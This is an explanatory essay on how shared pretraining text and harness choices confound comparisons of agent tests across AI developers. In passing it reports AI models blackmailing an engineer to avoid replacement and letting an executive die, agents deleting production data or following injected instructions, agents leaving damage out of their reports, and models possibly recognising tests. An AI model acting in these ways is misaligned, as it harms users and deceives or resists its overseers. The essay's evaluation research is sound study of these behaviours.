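# Shared pretraining data as a confounder when agent tests compare models from different developers

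## What is compared when one agent test is run on many developers' models

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files, query a database or send a message. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and a dozen other companies offer models that can be used in agents, and researchers studying agent behaviour usually test several companies' models at once. If the models behave alike, researchers tend to conclude that the behaviour is a property of current AI in general. If one model behaves worse than the rest, they tend to blame the company that trained it. Both conclusions depend on assumptions about what the models have in common and how they differ, and outsiders don't know much about either.

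### How developers make a model, and what they publish about it

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, much of it from the public web, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or agent. It includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example requests with good replies, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model towards the ones that scored well. A developer's post-training recipe is the data, rewards and procedure it uses in this stage. Post-training visibly changes how the model behaves. Milička (2024) points out in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* that a base model given a passage continues it, while an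 instruction-tuned model asks what to do with it or summarises it unasked.

Companies pretrain their models on some of the same raw material, as public summaries from two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, show. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content on a standard template. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, a free repository of web pages. Common Crawl also appears in OpenAI's summary for the newer GPT-6 Astra and in Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Both companies tick the same open-ended box for the amount of text, more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Both also run their own web crawlers, with collection periods that overlap from March 2024 to December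 2025, and both report that these crawlers collected technical material and content from document-sharing sites.

So the two models have a common source, but it is unclear how much text they share, because neither company gives proportions and each filters what it collects. Two developers could start from Common Crawl and keep quite different parts of it. The template also combines the training stages. Anthropic counts prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning within its text corpus, so a reader cannot tell how much of the total belongs to pretraining.

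Models can also come to resemble each other through synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote. OpenAI used its own models, including GPT-5.4, and unnamed third-party models to produce material that may include examples of instruction following, coding and safety. If a rival developer made any of those third-party models, the examples could reflect that rival's models' habits, though nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

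Developers disclose the aim of post-training and a few of its ingredients. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5.5 went through "substantial post-training" to bring its behaviour into line with the values in Claude's constitution, a document the company wrote for the purpose. OpenAI mentions experienced professionals who create examples of knowledge work. Neither description gives the rewards, the amount of each kind of data or the order of the steps, which one would need to explain why two agents behave differently.

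*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies' disclosures against 100 indicators, 34 of which concern the inputs to a model, such as data and computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met at most 3 of the 34. On the properties of the training data (size, languages, subject mix, outside access and replicability), the average score was 15%, and eight companies met none of the five indicators. Seven companies listed the capabilities they had optimised for in post-training. Twelve of the 13 published capability evaluations, but only two released the code and prompts needed to reproduce them, and none disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test data.

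Those scores predate the two companies' 2026 summaries, which added little beyond a named source and a size band. For *GPAI Training Transparency*, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin found 80 such summaries and complained of vague and incomplete entries. Enforcement of the duty began only on 2 August 2026, so later summaries may be better. Releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) does not settle what data went into it either. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all release weights, yet all three rank in the bottom half of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

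### A test with a database

In an agentic evaluation, a model uses tools over several steps, and evaluators score what it does. In the invented example used for most of what follows, a company asks an agent to tidy up its database and remove whatever nobody uses. The agent can reach both a practice copy and production, the live database that customers' orders depend on. The first file it opens contains a note identifying each one. Production has a table called "orders_old" that looks abandoned, but the billing program reads it every night. The evaluators run each model 100 times and count the runs in which the agent deletes anything from production.

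The model only produces text, so it needs other software, the harness (sometimes called a scaffold), to act on that text. The harness sends the model the instructions and a description of the tools, picks out any command in the reply, runs it, adds the output to the record and sends the record back. The loop continues until the model stops or reaches a limit on steps or tokens.

Small choices in this loop can change the result. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes several, and two apply to the database example. When the record grows too long for the model, some harnesses drop the oldest messages first. Those include the note about which database is live, so the agent may delete from production without seeing the warning. Harnesses also differ in how strictly they read a command. If the model misplaces a quotation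 mark, a strict harness rejects the command, which makes the model look careful, while a lenient one repairs and runs it, deleting the table.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, reports that changing only the harness shifted success rates on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Newer models have since overtaken both, and these coding figures do not transfer to deletions. Still, it would be surprising if the harness had no effect on deletions, since a deletion can depend on a single command.

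### Two errors from one set of results

Suppose the agents delete production data in 31% of runs with developer A's model, 27% with B's, 33% with C's and 12% with D's. With 100 runs per model, the standard error at a true rate of 30% is about 4.6 percentage points, so the differences among A, B and C could easily be chance. D differs from each of the others by more than three standard errors, which chance is unlikely to explain. Even so, a write-up could be wrong to treat the agreement among three developers' models as confirmation that agents delete production data in about 30% of runs, and it could be wrong to credit D's lower rate to its safety training.

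The first half risks false generality, because readers may take agreement among related models for independent confirmation. A, B and C may all have learned about databases from the same web pages, including the same forum answers that recommend dropping any table with "old" in its name. If so, the three results are closer to one result than to three independent ones. The rates are still correct, and anyone who deploys A, B or C today should worry about them. But the agreement does not show that every capable agent would do the same, including one pretrained on different text.

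The second half risks false attribution, which is crediting a difference to one developer's training when data, harness or scoring caused it. Perhaps the evaluators ran D's model inside D's own coding product, which asks for confirmation before running any destructive command. The harness would then be a confounder, a factor that influences the measured behaviour and varies with the factor credited for it. Every run with D's model also used D's harness, so the evaluators cannot tell from the results which of them kept the tables safe.

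Evaluators can address this confounder by running all four models in the same harness. Zhu and colleagues argue for this, so that evaluators can attribute the remaining differences to the model under test. But each model is a base model plus a recipe, and a common harness doesn't separate the effects of the two. D may differ from the others because its pretraining data held fewer bad forum answers, or because its recipe rewarded asking first.

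### What goes into a measured rate

It helps to write the deletion rate for one model, in one set of runs, as a sum:

measured rate = overall average + base model + recipe + (base model × recipe) + harness + task + site + chance

Each term is the number of percentage points by which that factor pushes the result above or below the average. (Rates cannot leave the range from 0 to 100%, so statisticians usually write such a sum for the log-odds of a deletion. The logic is the same.)

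The base-model term covers everything the model brings from pretraining, including what it has learned about databases and which habits of administrators it tends to reproduce. The recipe term is the average effect of one developer's post-training across the base models it might have started from. The product in brackets is their interaction, the extra effect of pairing a particular base model with a particular recipe. For example, a recipe that rewards asking before touching live data will have much more effect on a base model that can tell live data from a copy than on one that cannot.

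The task term reflects the particular scenario, since an agent that deletes "orders_old" might leave a table called "customers" alone. Repeating the same prompt does not remove this effect. Milička warns that the repeated runs are not independent trials. Strictly speaking, they are independent draws for that one prompt, but 100 of them still cover only one scenario and provide almost no evidence about other clean-up jobs.

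A site is one testing team with its own staff, machines and implementation of the test. Two teams can follow the same written protocol but access the model through different hosting companies, or use different judge models (language models that score another model's transcript). Epoch AI found that benchmark scores for open models shifted with the hosting company, partly because some hosts returned errors or cut replies short. A broken run counts as a failure on an ordinary benchmark, but it is likely to count as a success in the database test, because an agent that never gets to act deletes nothing. The remaining variation is due to chance. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can delete the table in one run and not in the next.

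The sum is simpler than reality. It has no term for a harness that happens to suit one company's models better than another's, and Zhu and colleagues give harness compatibility as one reason why scores differ. Even this short version shows where the trouble lies, though. Compare A and D in the same harness, on the same task, at the same site, and those three terms cancel:

A's rate − D's rate = difference in base model + difference in recipe + difference in interaction + chance

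The 19-point difference might come entirely from the post-training recipes or entirely from the base models. D could even have the worse recipe but a base model good enough to outweigh it. More runs would shrink the chance term but wouldn't separate these two effects, because each developer supplies one finished model and nobody has tested D's base model with A's recipe. Every difference between developers' models therefore combines the effects of post-training with those of any pretraining they did not share. Estimating the two separately requires testing several recipes on one base model, or one recipe on several base models.

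The base-model term can be split into a part that comes from pretraining text shared by all four models and a part that comes from each developer's own text. The shared part is the same for every model, so it cancels out of the differences between models but remains in full in their average. It is also a shared cause of agreement among them. Adding models from more developers averages out the peculiarities of individual training recipes, but it does not shrink the shared part if those models were also trained on that text. Preregistration, in which teams publicly fix their hypotheses, models, prompts, scoring and analysis before they collect data, does not shrink it either.

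Researchers interpret these comparisons in four ways. Some think agreement across developers shows a general property of current models. Others think models from different developers are not independent observations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. A third group attributes the differences between models to each developer's post-training. A fourth thinks the test setup, especially the harness, produces much of what the other groups attribute to the model.

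## The view that agreement across developers shows a general property of current models

Rival companies build their models separately, each with its own architecture, data mixture and post-training rewards. Each also has a commercial reason to find and remove bad behaviour before release. So when models from five companies all delete a production database, it is hard to believe that five teams made the same mistake by coincidence. On this view, the behaviour more likely comes from the current way of building agents, and a sixth company's model would probably show it too.

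People often reason this way. A doctor who reads 39°C on a mercury thermometer and again on an electronic one stops suspecting a broken thermometer, because the two work differently and are unlikely to fail in the same way. The argument is strongest against the suggestion that one company's post-training caused the behaviour. If models show the same behaviour after several different post-training recipes, developed independently, no single recipe explains it.

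### A blackmail test from 2025

Anthropic drew this inference explicitly in its June 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, which covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the main scenario. The model works inside a fictional company and learns from internal emails that the company is about to replace it and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. The researchers left the model two real options: accept being replaced, or threaten to expose the engineer.

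Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme version of the test, most of the models cancelled an emergency alert and let a company executive die. The researchers took the consistency across developers as "a sign of a more fundamental risk from agentic large language models".

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears from the percentages. Nolan gives rates for only five of the 16 models, and the argument also depends on the other eleven. The researchers also acknowledged that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, which real deployments seldom do. When a scenario has only two options, several models can choose the same one without having much else in common. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a test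 on ten models in which the blackmail rate fell from 38.73% to 1.21% once the agents had an external channel for escalating their concerns.

Newer models have since replaced all five, and reruns in 2026 gave quite different results. *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) mainly studies a prompting method, using four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but it also includes agentic-misalignment probes, where the rate of harmful actions was 0% in all 16 conditions. *TrustMI* (2026) ran 12 variants of the Anthropic scenarios on six open-weight models from three families, adjusting the models' internal activations to make them trust other people's claims more or less. With the strongest adjustment towards distrust, five of the six took harmful actions in fewer than 6% of runs, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B stayed above that level. More trust led to more leaking of confidential documents,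 which an outsider asks for in the scenario, but not to more blackmail, which nobody asks for. So the behaviours that the 2025 study grouped together may not have a single cause.

These results count against the idea that blackmail is built into agents based on language models. They don't settle it, because the scenario has been public since June 2025 and newer models may have been trained on text about it. If so, several developers' models could all score zero because they recognise the test, and their agreement on not blackmailing would again come from shared text.

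Less contrived tests also find agreement. *OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek on 356 tasks with real tools, all in the same harness. A judge model found unsafe behaviour in 49% to 73% of the tasks in which the agent reached the dangerous point. Scripts that checked the final state of the files and websites found it in 32% to 52%. Every model did badly by both measures. But these figures can't show what the agents were responding to, because nobody ran the same tasks without the danger.

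### Incidents rebuilt with and without the hazard

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) supply the missing comparison in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. Their framework, ROGUE-AI, turns public reports of agent accidents into controlled experiments. They built 108 offline replications of 96 incidents from 253 reports, using synthetic data. Of these replications, 106 have at least one matched control, which keeps the task but removes the hazard (the reported cause of the accident).

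One incident resembles the database example. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. In the replication, a user asks the agent to repair a broken search function in a demo application. According to a file in the project, tests and production share one database, and the test setup recreates a table in it. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair therefore wipes 1,206 production records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database, so running them does no damage. Across the five models, agents wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions.

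Wang and colleagues define the effect of the hazard on a model M as a difference between two probabilities:

effect on M = P(harm, when the experimenters include the hazard) − P(harm, when they remove it)

The difference has this meaning only if the harm is possible with the hazard and impossible without it, and the two versions are otherwise identical. The team checked the first two conditions with scripted agents that behave recklessly, and the third by comparing the files, tools and prompts. Seven replications failed that comparison, so part of their difference may come from a faulty control. A model from a different company than the builder's also checked that an ordinary attempt at each replication's task would run into the hazard. After each session, code checked the final state of the files, accounts or messages to determine whether harm had occurred. The team didn't rely on the agent's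 own report for this, since agents often leave out the damage.

Five models from four developers then ran three times in each condition.

| Model | Developer | Harm with the hazard | Harm in controls | Harm with the hazard, injected instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | OpenAI | 18% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | OpenAI | 25% | 0% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 19% | 1% | 0% |
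| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 31% | 1% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 33% | 0% | 28% |

The last column covers cases in which someone plants an instruction in a web page, email or document and the agent follows it. The developers' models differ a good deal in these cases. Their rates are closer together over the whole set, and every model's rate is far above its control rate. GPT-5.6-luna, for instance, caused harm in 64 of 357 incident sessions and in 1 of 549 control sessions.

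The paper's headline figure, that the reported harm recurred in 89% of the 108 replications, includes more than the main runs of these five models. In those runs, at least one of the five caused the harm in 57 replications. Older or weaker models added 23 more without any change to the replication, and the remaining 16 needed extra turns, a missing product detail or some other repair. The 18% to 33% range does not estimate how often agents cause damage in ordinary work, because the team started from cases that had already gone wrong.

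The causal claim about the hazard is still strong, and it doesn't require the models to be independent. Each model is compared with itself, with and without the hazard. Its pretraining, recipe and harness are the same in both conditions, so those terms cancel in the sum from the database example, leaving only the hazard and chance. The result would stand even if DeepSeek's model were a near copy of OpenAI's, because these are five separate experiments.

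The result holds for each model on average over the replications, but not necessarily for each model in each replication. With only three runs per condition, one model's result in one replication is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues therefore pooled the five models to judge single replications, and found a statistically significant effect in 32 and a suggestive one in 23. When they reran 15 of the replications 30 times each with GPT-5.6-luna, the same ones produced harm as before, and none of 600 control sessions did.

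### Why the five models respond alike

All five models caused harm in 18 of the replications, none did in 51, and they split on the other 39. If each model's chance of causing harm had equaled its average rate in every replication, all five would be expected to cause harm in about six replications and none in about one. So the models tend to cause harm in the same replications. Wang and colleagues attribute 75% of the variance in harm rates to differences between replications, 18% to the type of cause and only 2% to differences between models.

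The 2% does not prove that the behaviour is general, because comparing the models cannot reveal what they all share, as with the four database agents. The figure would be about 2% if all five models had learned the same careless habit from the same web pages, but also if every capable agent fell for the same hazards regardless of training. The experiment varied the hazard but not the training, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

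Some details support this view, because part of the agreement comes from the environment. In two of the replications, a malicious mail server copies every message, so any agent that sends an email causes harm, and its training hardly matters. In other cases the agents lacked information. A judge model read 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and found that in 100 of them no tool output had shown the hazard before the damage. An agent pretrained on completely different data would probably have caused harm in many of those sessions too, unless it tended to inspect its environment before acting. The claim of generality is plausible in these cases, but more because of the task than because of the number of developers.

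The other 64 sessions are harder to interpret. In them, a tool output had shown the hazard, and the agent never named it as a danger before acting. ROGUE-AI gives no way to tell whether a common habit of not noticing comes from shared pretraining text, from post-training at every company that rewards finishing the job, or from a limit of language models in general.

Models with similar harm rates can also fail in different ways, which a table of those rates would not show. Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions, went back to the first harmful step in each, and had the same model choose again after a single change, such as an added warning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went ahead in 22 of its 49 sessions even with the hazard spelled out immediately beforehand, as did Gemini 3.5 Flash in 15 of its 49. GPT-5.6-luna did so in none of its 34 sessions, and in 16 of them a warning at either of two points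 at least halved the harm.

A more direct concern is that the models had read about these accidents. To check, the team showed three models the opening of each replication and asked which incident it came from. The models named the right one in only 12 of 108 cases, and those 12 produced significant or suggestive effects about as often as the rest (7 of 12, against 48 of 96). Memory of the news reports is therefore unlikely to explain the results. The check did not cover what the models may have absorbed from millions of ordinary pages about databases and shell commands. Agents based on Claude, Gemini and GPT built the replications, which may have introduced a separate bias.

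### The same inference about writing systems

Agreement across developers can easily support a different conclusion, as a study that did not test agents shows. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked four models the same ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether a script runs from right to left or has a religious use. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Fukui chose them from four organisations to make shared training data less likely, and calls them independent throughout.

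For each question, Fukui calculated how far a model's rates of false yeses and false noes departed from what guessing by base rate would give. Between pairs of models, these departures had correlations of 0.85 to 0.98. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 172 items. Given their overall accuracies of 74.5% to 81.5%, only five or six such items would be expected if errors were independent and all items were equally difficult. Fukui calls the convergence the "strongest form of evidence" in the data for the paper's central claim.

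That claim, however, is that the bias comes from text which all four models learned from. Fukui introduces the models as independent, but his explanation of the result relies on a source they share. His conclusion may well be right. Models that share a large body of text should share its stereotypes, and on 75 of the 172 items all four wrongly reported that a script had a religious use. But the agreement supports this conclusion only if the models have a common source and so are not independent.

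Even here, factors other than common text could explain the agreement. Each correlation compares two models over just ten questions. Some questions are harder than others, which makes any group of test-takers miss the same ones. The answer key is also open to dispute, as Fukui acknowledges. A historian of religion might count Mongolian and Manchu as religious scripts because scribes often used them to copy Buddhist sutras, in which case the models' shared answers would be correct. Fukui dropped the religion question and still found average correlations of 0.87 for false yeses and 0.94 for false noes, so that question does not account for the whole pattern.

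In the blackmail study, Anthropic's researchers saw models from several developers behave alike and inferred a risk in agentic models in general. Fukui also saw similar errors across developers, but attributed them to a fault in the models' shared pretraining data. Either explanation would produce much the same pattern in both studies, which makes it hard to argue from agreement alone.

### The inference step by step

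Written out, the argument from agreement to generality runs as follows.

1. Models from several developers all show a certain behaviour in the same test.
2. The behaviour is real, and neither the harness nor the scoring produced the agreement.
3. The models are independent, in the sense that if the behaviour were not general, finding it in one developer's model would not make it more likely in another's. This is the independence premise.
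4. If the behaviour were not general, it would therefore be very unlikely to appear in all of them.
5. So the behaviour is probably general, and other capable agents will show it too, including agents trained on different text.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a behaviour which is not general has a 30% chance of appearing in any one developer's model, while a general one always appears. If the five developers' models are independent, the chance that all five show a non-general behaviour is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, so unanimous agreement favours generality by roughly 400 to 1. If all five models inherited the behaviour or its absence from the same text, that chance is 30%, and agreement favours generality by only about 3 to 1. Real models lie between these extremes. Researchers have begun to measure how strongly models' errors depend on one another,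 and any such dependence lowers the odds.

Even without step 3, the first two steps support a warning about the models on sale today, whatever makes them fail alike. For the 18 replications in which all five of Wang and colleagues' models caused harm, switching to another of the five would be a poor safeguard, and keeping production credentials out of the agent's reach would be a better one. A note stating the hazard and its consequence also reduced harm for all five models in tests on the replications that each had repeated most. Harm rates fell from between 85% and 98% of sessions to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at most 62% for the others.

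The warning applies only to the versions tested, though. Wang and colleagues later ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of the replications, excluding those where a safety filter or a setup error had interfered. It caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same set. In five of these replications, it caused no harm although at least four of the earlier models had.

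## The view that models from different developers are not independent observations

Agreement between models is evidence that a finding is general only if the models are independent, and critics argue that models from different developers are too closely related for that. The same problem arose in anthropology in the 1880s, when Edward Tylor compared marriage customs across several hundred societies and the statistician Francis Galton asked how many of them had developed their customs separately. If a group of societies had inherited a custom from common ancestors or copied it from neighbours, Tylor was counting one case many times. This became known as Galton's problem.

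Linguists also work with observations that are not independent. Jäger (2026) explains in *Computational Typology* that two languages can share a feature through common ancestry or through contact between their speakers, so statistical tests that assume independent observations don't work without adjustment. For example, languages with more speakers seem to have more distinct speech sounds. The trend looks very strong worldwide, but it is weak within each large region and reversed in some. Languages with few speakers and languages with few sounds both occur mostly in Australia, Oceania and the Americas, so much of the worldwide trend may come from the histories of a few regions.

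On this view, models from five developers do not count as five independent observations, because the models can be related through common web text, training on one another's outputs, copied weights, and published tests that end up in later training data.

### Common web text

Developers have long drawn on the same public text. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, list GPT, Llama, PaLM, Jamba and Phi, from five different companies, as models trained on parts of Common Crawl. To test whether such overlap makes models more alike, they built pairs of training sets that shared a chosen proportion of their contents, trained a model on each, and compared the models' internal representations (the numbers by which a model encodes its input). Their text models were small GPT-style networks trained on Shakespeare or on simple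 children's stories. In nearly all of their setups, the representations were more similar when the training sets overlapped more. Because the researchers set the overlap themselves, this is causal evidence, but it covers only the internal representations of tiny models that could not be run as agents.

Models trained on different text can also become similar. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 versions of models saved at different points in pretraining. Some models were trained on OpenWebText and others on the Pile, two large text collections. The study measured the probability each version gave to words in ordinary English sentences. In every model, these probabilities first tracked how common a word is, then how often it follows the word before it, and then the frequency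 of longer and longer sequences. Word frequency, sequence frequency and similarity in meaning to the context explained up to 98% of the variation in these probabilities.

The team also trained three different architectures on the same text in the same order. After the first 80 training steps, the word probabilities of any two models had a correlation of at least 0.93. A developer's choice of architecture therefore seems to add little independence when the text is the same, at least for predicting words.

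The similarity across the two text collections may mean that any large body of English produces much the same base model. If so, a developer who avoided Common Crawl altogether would gain little independence. But a habit that appears whatever text a model learns from is also what people mean by a general property, so critics of the argument from agreement can't simply count this result as support.

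### Text written by other models

A model trained on the outputs of another company's model may pick up that model's habits along with the content. Most of this is ordinary imitation. If the examples show an assistant that finishes the job without asking questions, the new model learns to do the same. Mixed sources are common even in research. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to write nearly 15 million documents to pretrain their own models.

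A stranger route is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. For example, the experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard replies that contain anything besides numbers and separators, then use the rest to train a "student" that starts as a copy of the same model. The instruction about cats isn't in the student's training data, but in some cases the student names the cat as its favourite animal far more often after training.

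Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. LoRA is a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In a test with a preference for wolves, the student, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all of the weights, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of a conversation. At rank 32, the figure fell from 50% to 13% when the researchers left out the system prompt that the student had seen in training.

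So subliminal learning is probably a minor channel between companies that pretrain their own models and then train all of their weights. It could matter more among the many products that smaller firms make by applying LoRA to the same open model. Nief and colleagues tested only open models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so their explanation may not cover GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in which Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect. For agent tests, ordinary imitation of another model's visible behaviour seems the larger worry.

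### Copied weights

Many released models are built from someone else's model. This is fairly easy to detect when the weights are public. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test the hypothesis that two models started training from separate random weights by comparing the models' similarity with what they would expect if the hypothesis were true. They correctly identified every related pair among the 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models. They also used a second test, which locates the related parts of two models, to trace how Meta cut down Llama 3.1-8B to make the starting point for Llama 3.2-3B.

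Evaluators could use such tests to avoid counting one model twice. But "independent" here means only that the models started from different random weights, so two such models would pass even if they were trained on exactly the same web pages. The tests also require access to the trained weights, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep private for their leading models.

An older method works from outputs alone. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed it from population genetics, where researchers estimate how closely two populations are related from how often they carry the same variants of a gene. The researchers gave each model 128 unfinished snippets of text, sampled 32 continuations of each, and compared any two models by

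S = Σ P₁(t|c) P₂(t|c) / √( Σ P₁(t|c)² × Σ P₂(t|c)² )

where P₁(t|c) is how often the first model continues snippet c with text t, and each sum runs over all snippets and continuations. S is 1 if the two models have identical habits and 0 if they never choose the same continuation. A standard tree-building procedure then turns the similarities into a family tree.

The method recovered the correct tree for five descendants of Mistral 7B whose ancestry was public. Applied to 111 open and 45 closed models, it mostly grouped them by developer. But one cluster mixed OPT, Pythia and a small Falcon model, which come from three organisations and share no weights. Yax and colleagues point out that each was trained on its own version of Common Crawl, but they offered this explanation after seeing the tree and didn't test it by changing any model's data. Developers have since replaced all of these models,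 but the cluster was an early hint that shared training text can make the outputs of different developers' models detectably similar.

### Published tests, and what models learn from reading about AI

Tests of AI behaviour, and the news stories and arguments about them, are also web text that later models may learn from. Tice and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on whether training on text about AI changes how a model behaves. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on the same general web text, varying only the material about AI. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. For two others, they kept the original text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems behaving badly or well in high-stakes situations.

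They then tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or gathering resources. They had written the synthetic documents to match 2,671 of these scenarios and held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would carry over to them. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
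|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same post-training, which consisted of instruction tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by training on 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary web text now chose the misaligned action in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The gap between them had narrowed from 36 points to 25, so about 70% of it remained, though this figure is rough because the prompts differed between the two measurements. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI now chose the misaligned action less often than the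 one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

Applying these results to commercial agents is a large extrapolation. *Alignment Pretraining* trained each model once, so it couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs. It used no reinforcement learning of the kind frontier developers now rely on, and most of the safety examples in post-training dealt with misuse by people, not with an AI's own ambitions. More post-training might remove more of the effect, but a choice between two written options may understate what persists when a model acts. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which standard alignment training made a model behave safely on chat-like prompts while its misalignment persisted on agentic tasks. The models in *Alignment Pretraining*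 were too weak to run as agents, so the experiment can't show which of these two possibilities matters more.

The experiment supports one half of the case against independence, since text that several developers collect can affect how all of their models behave, even after post-training. But it also gives a reason for doubt, because the model trained on ordinary web text and the one trained with added well-behaved documents shared about 99% of their pretraining text and still differed by 36 points. Adding well-behaved documents only in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well, leaving the finished model at 15.2% misaligned choices, compared with 13.2% when the researchers added ten times as many throughout. Two companies could therefore start from nearly the same crawl and end up with quite different agents because of a small amount of text that each chose late in training.

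This makes it difficult to rerun a famous scenario. When Anthropic published its blackmail test in June 2025, the training data of the 16 models tested presumably contained nothing about its fictional company. Anthropic's and OpenAI's crawlers both kept collecting pages for months afterwards, so the training data of a model released in 2026 may well include the scenario, news coverage of it and arguments about what the AI should have done. If the newer model never blackmails anyone, it may have had better post-training, it may recognise the setup as a test, or its developer may have trained it on this scenario. Familiarity could also raise the blackmail rate if the training data includes many retellings in which the AI goes through with the threat. A rerun therefore changes both the model and its knowledge of the test, and it does so for several developers at once.

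In *Alignment Pretraining*, training on documents about badly behaved AI raised misaligned choices by 6 points on the questions the documents matched and left the held-back questions unchanged. This is weak evidence because each model was trained only once, but it suggests that training on documents about a scenario can change behaviour in that scenario alone. Evaluators could check for this by writing a new story with the same structure as a famous test scenario and running both on the same model. If the agent blackmails in the new version but not in the famous one, its good behaviour in the famous one is little evidence of how it behaves in general.

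### Shared mistakes in question answering

Researchers have measured dependence between models mostly with exam questions, because a wrong answer is easy to compare across hundreds of models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took the questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option. Agreement on correct answers doesn't enter into this at all. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions:

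| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Rate expected from random guessing | 13% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more on their wrong answers, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face data, and models with the same base architecture did so by about 8. Both increases are modest compared with the agreement rate of about 40% for pairs of average accuracy that share neither. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the two have no publicly stated connection.

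For their third dataset, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairs, and labelled 450 of the pairs by hand. The models' differences from the human ratings were strongly correlated, at around 0.65 for models of average accuracy from different companies. This is the task closest to ordinary office work, but the models could also have differed from the ratings in the same way because the team's labels were wrong.

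Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if they have nothing else in common. So their measure takes the agreement they observed, subtracts what they would expect from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides by the largest excess possible:

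similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

On this measure too, the mistakes of more capable models were more alike.

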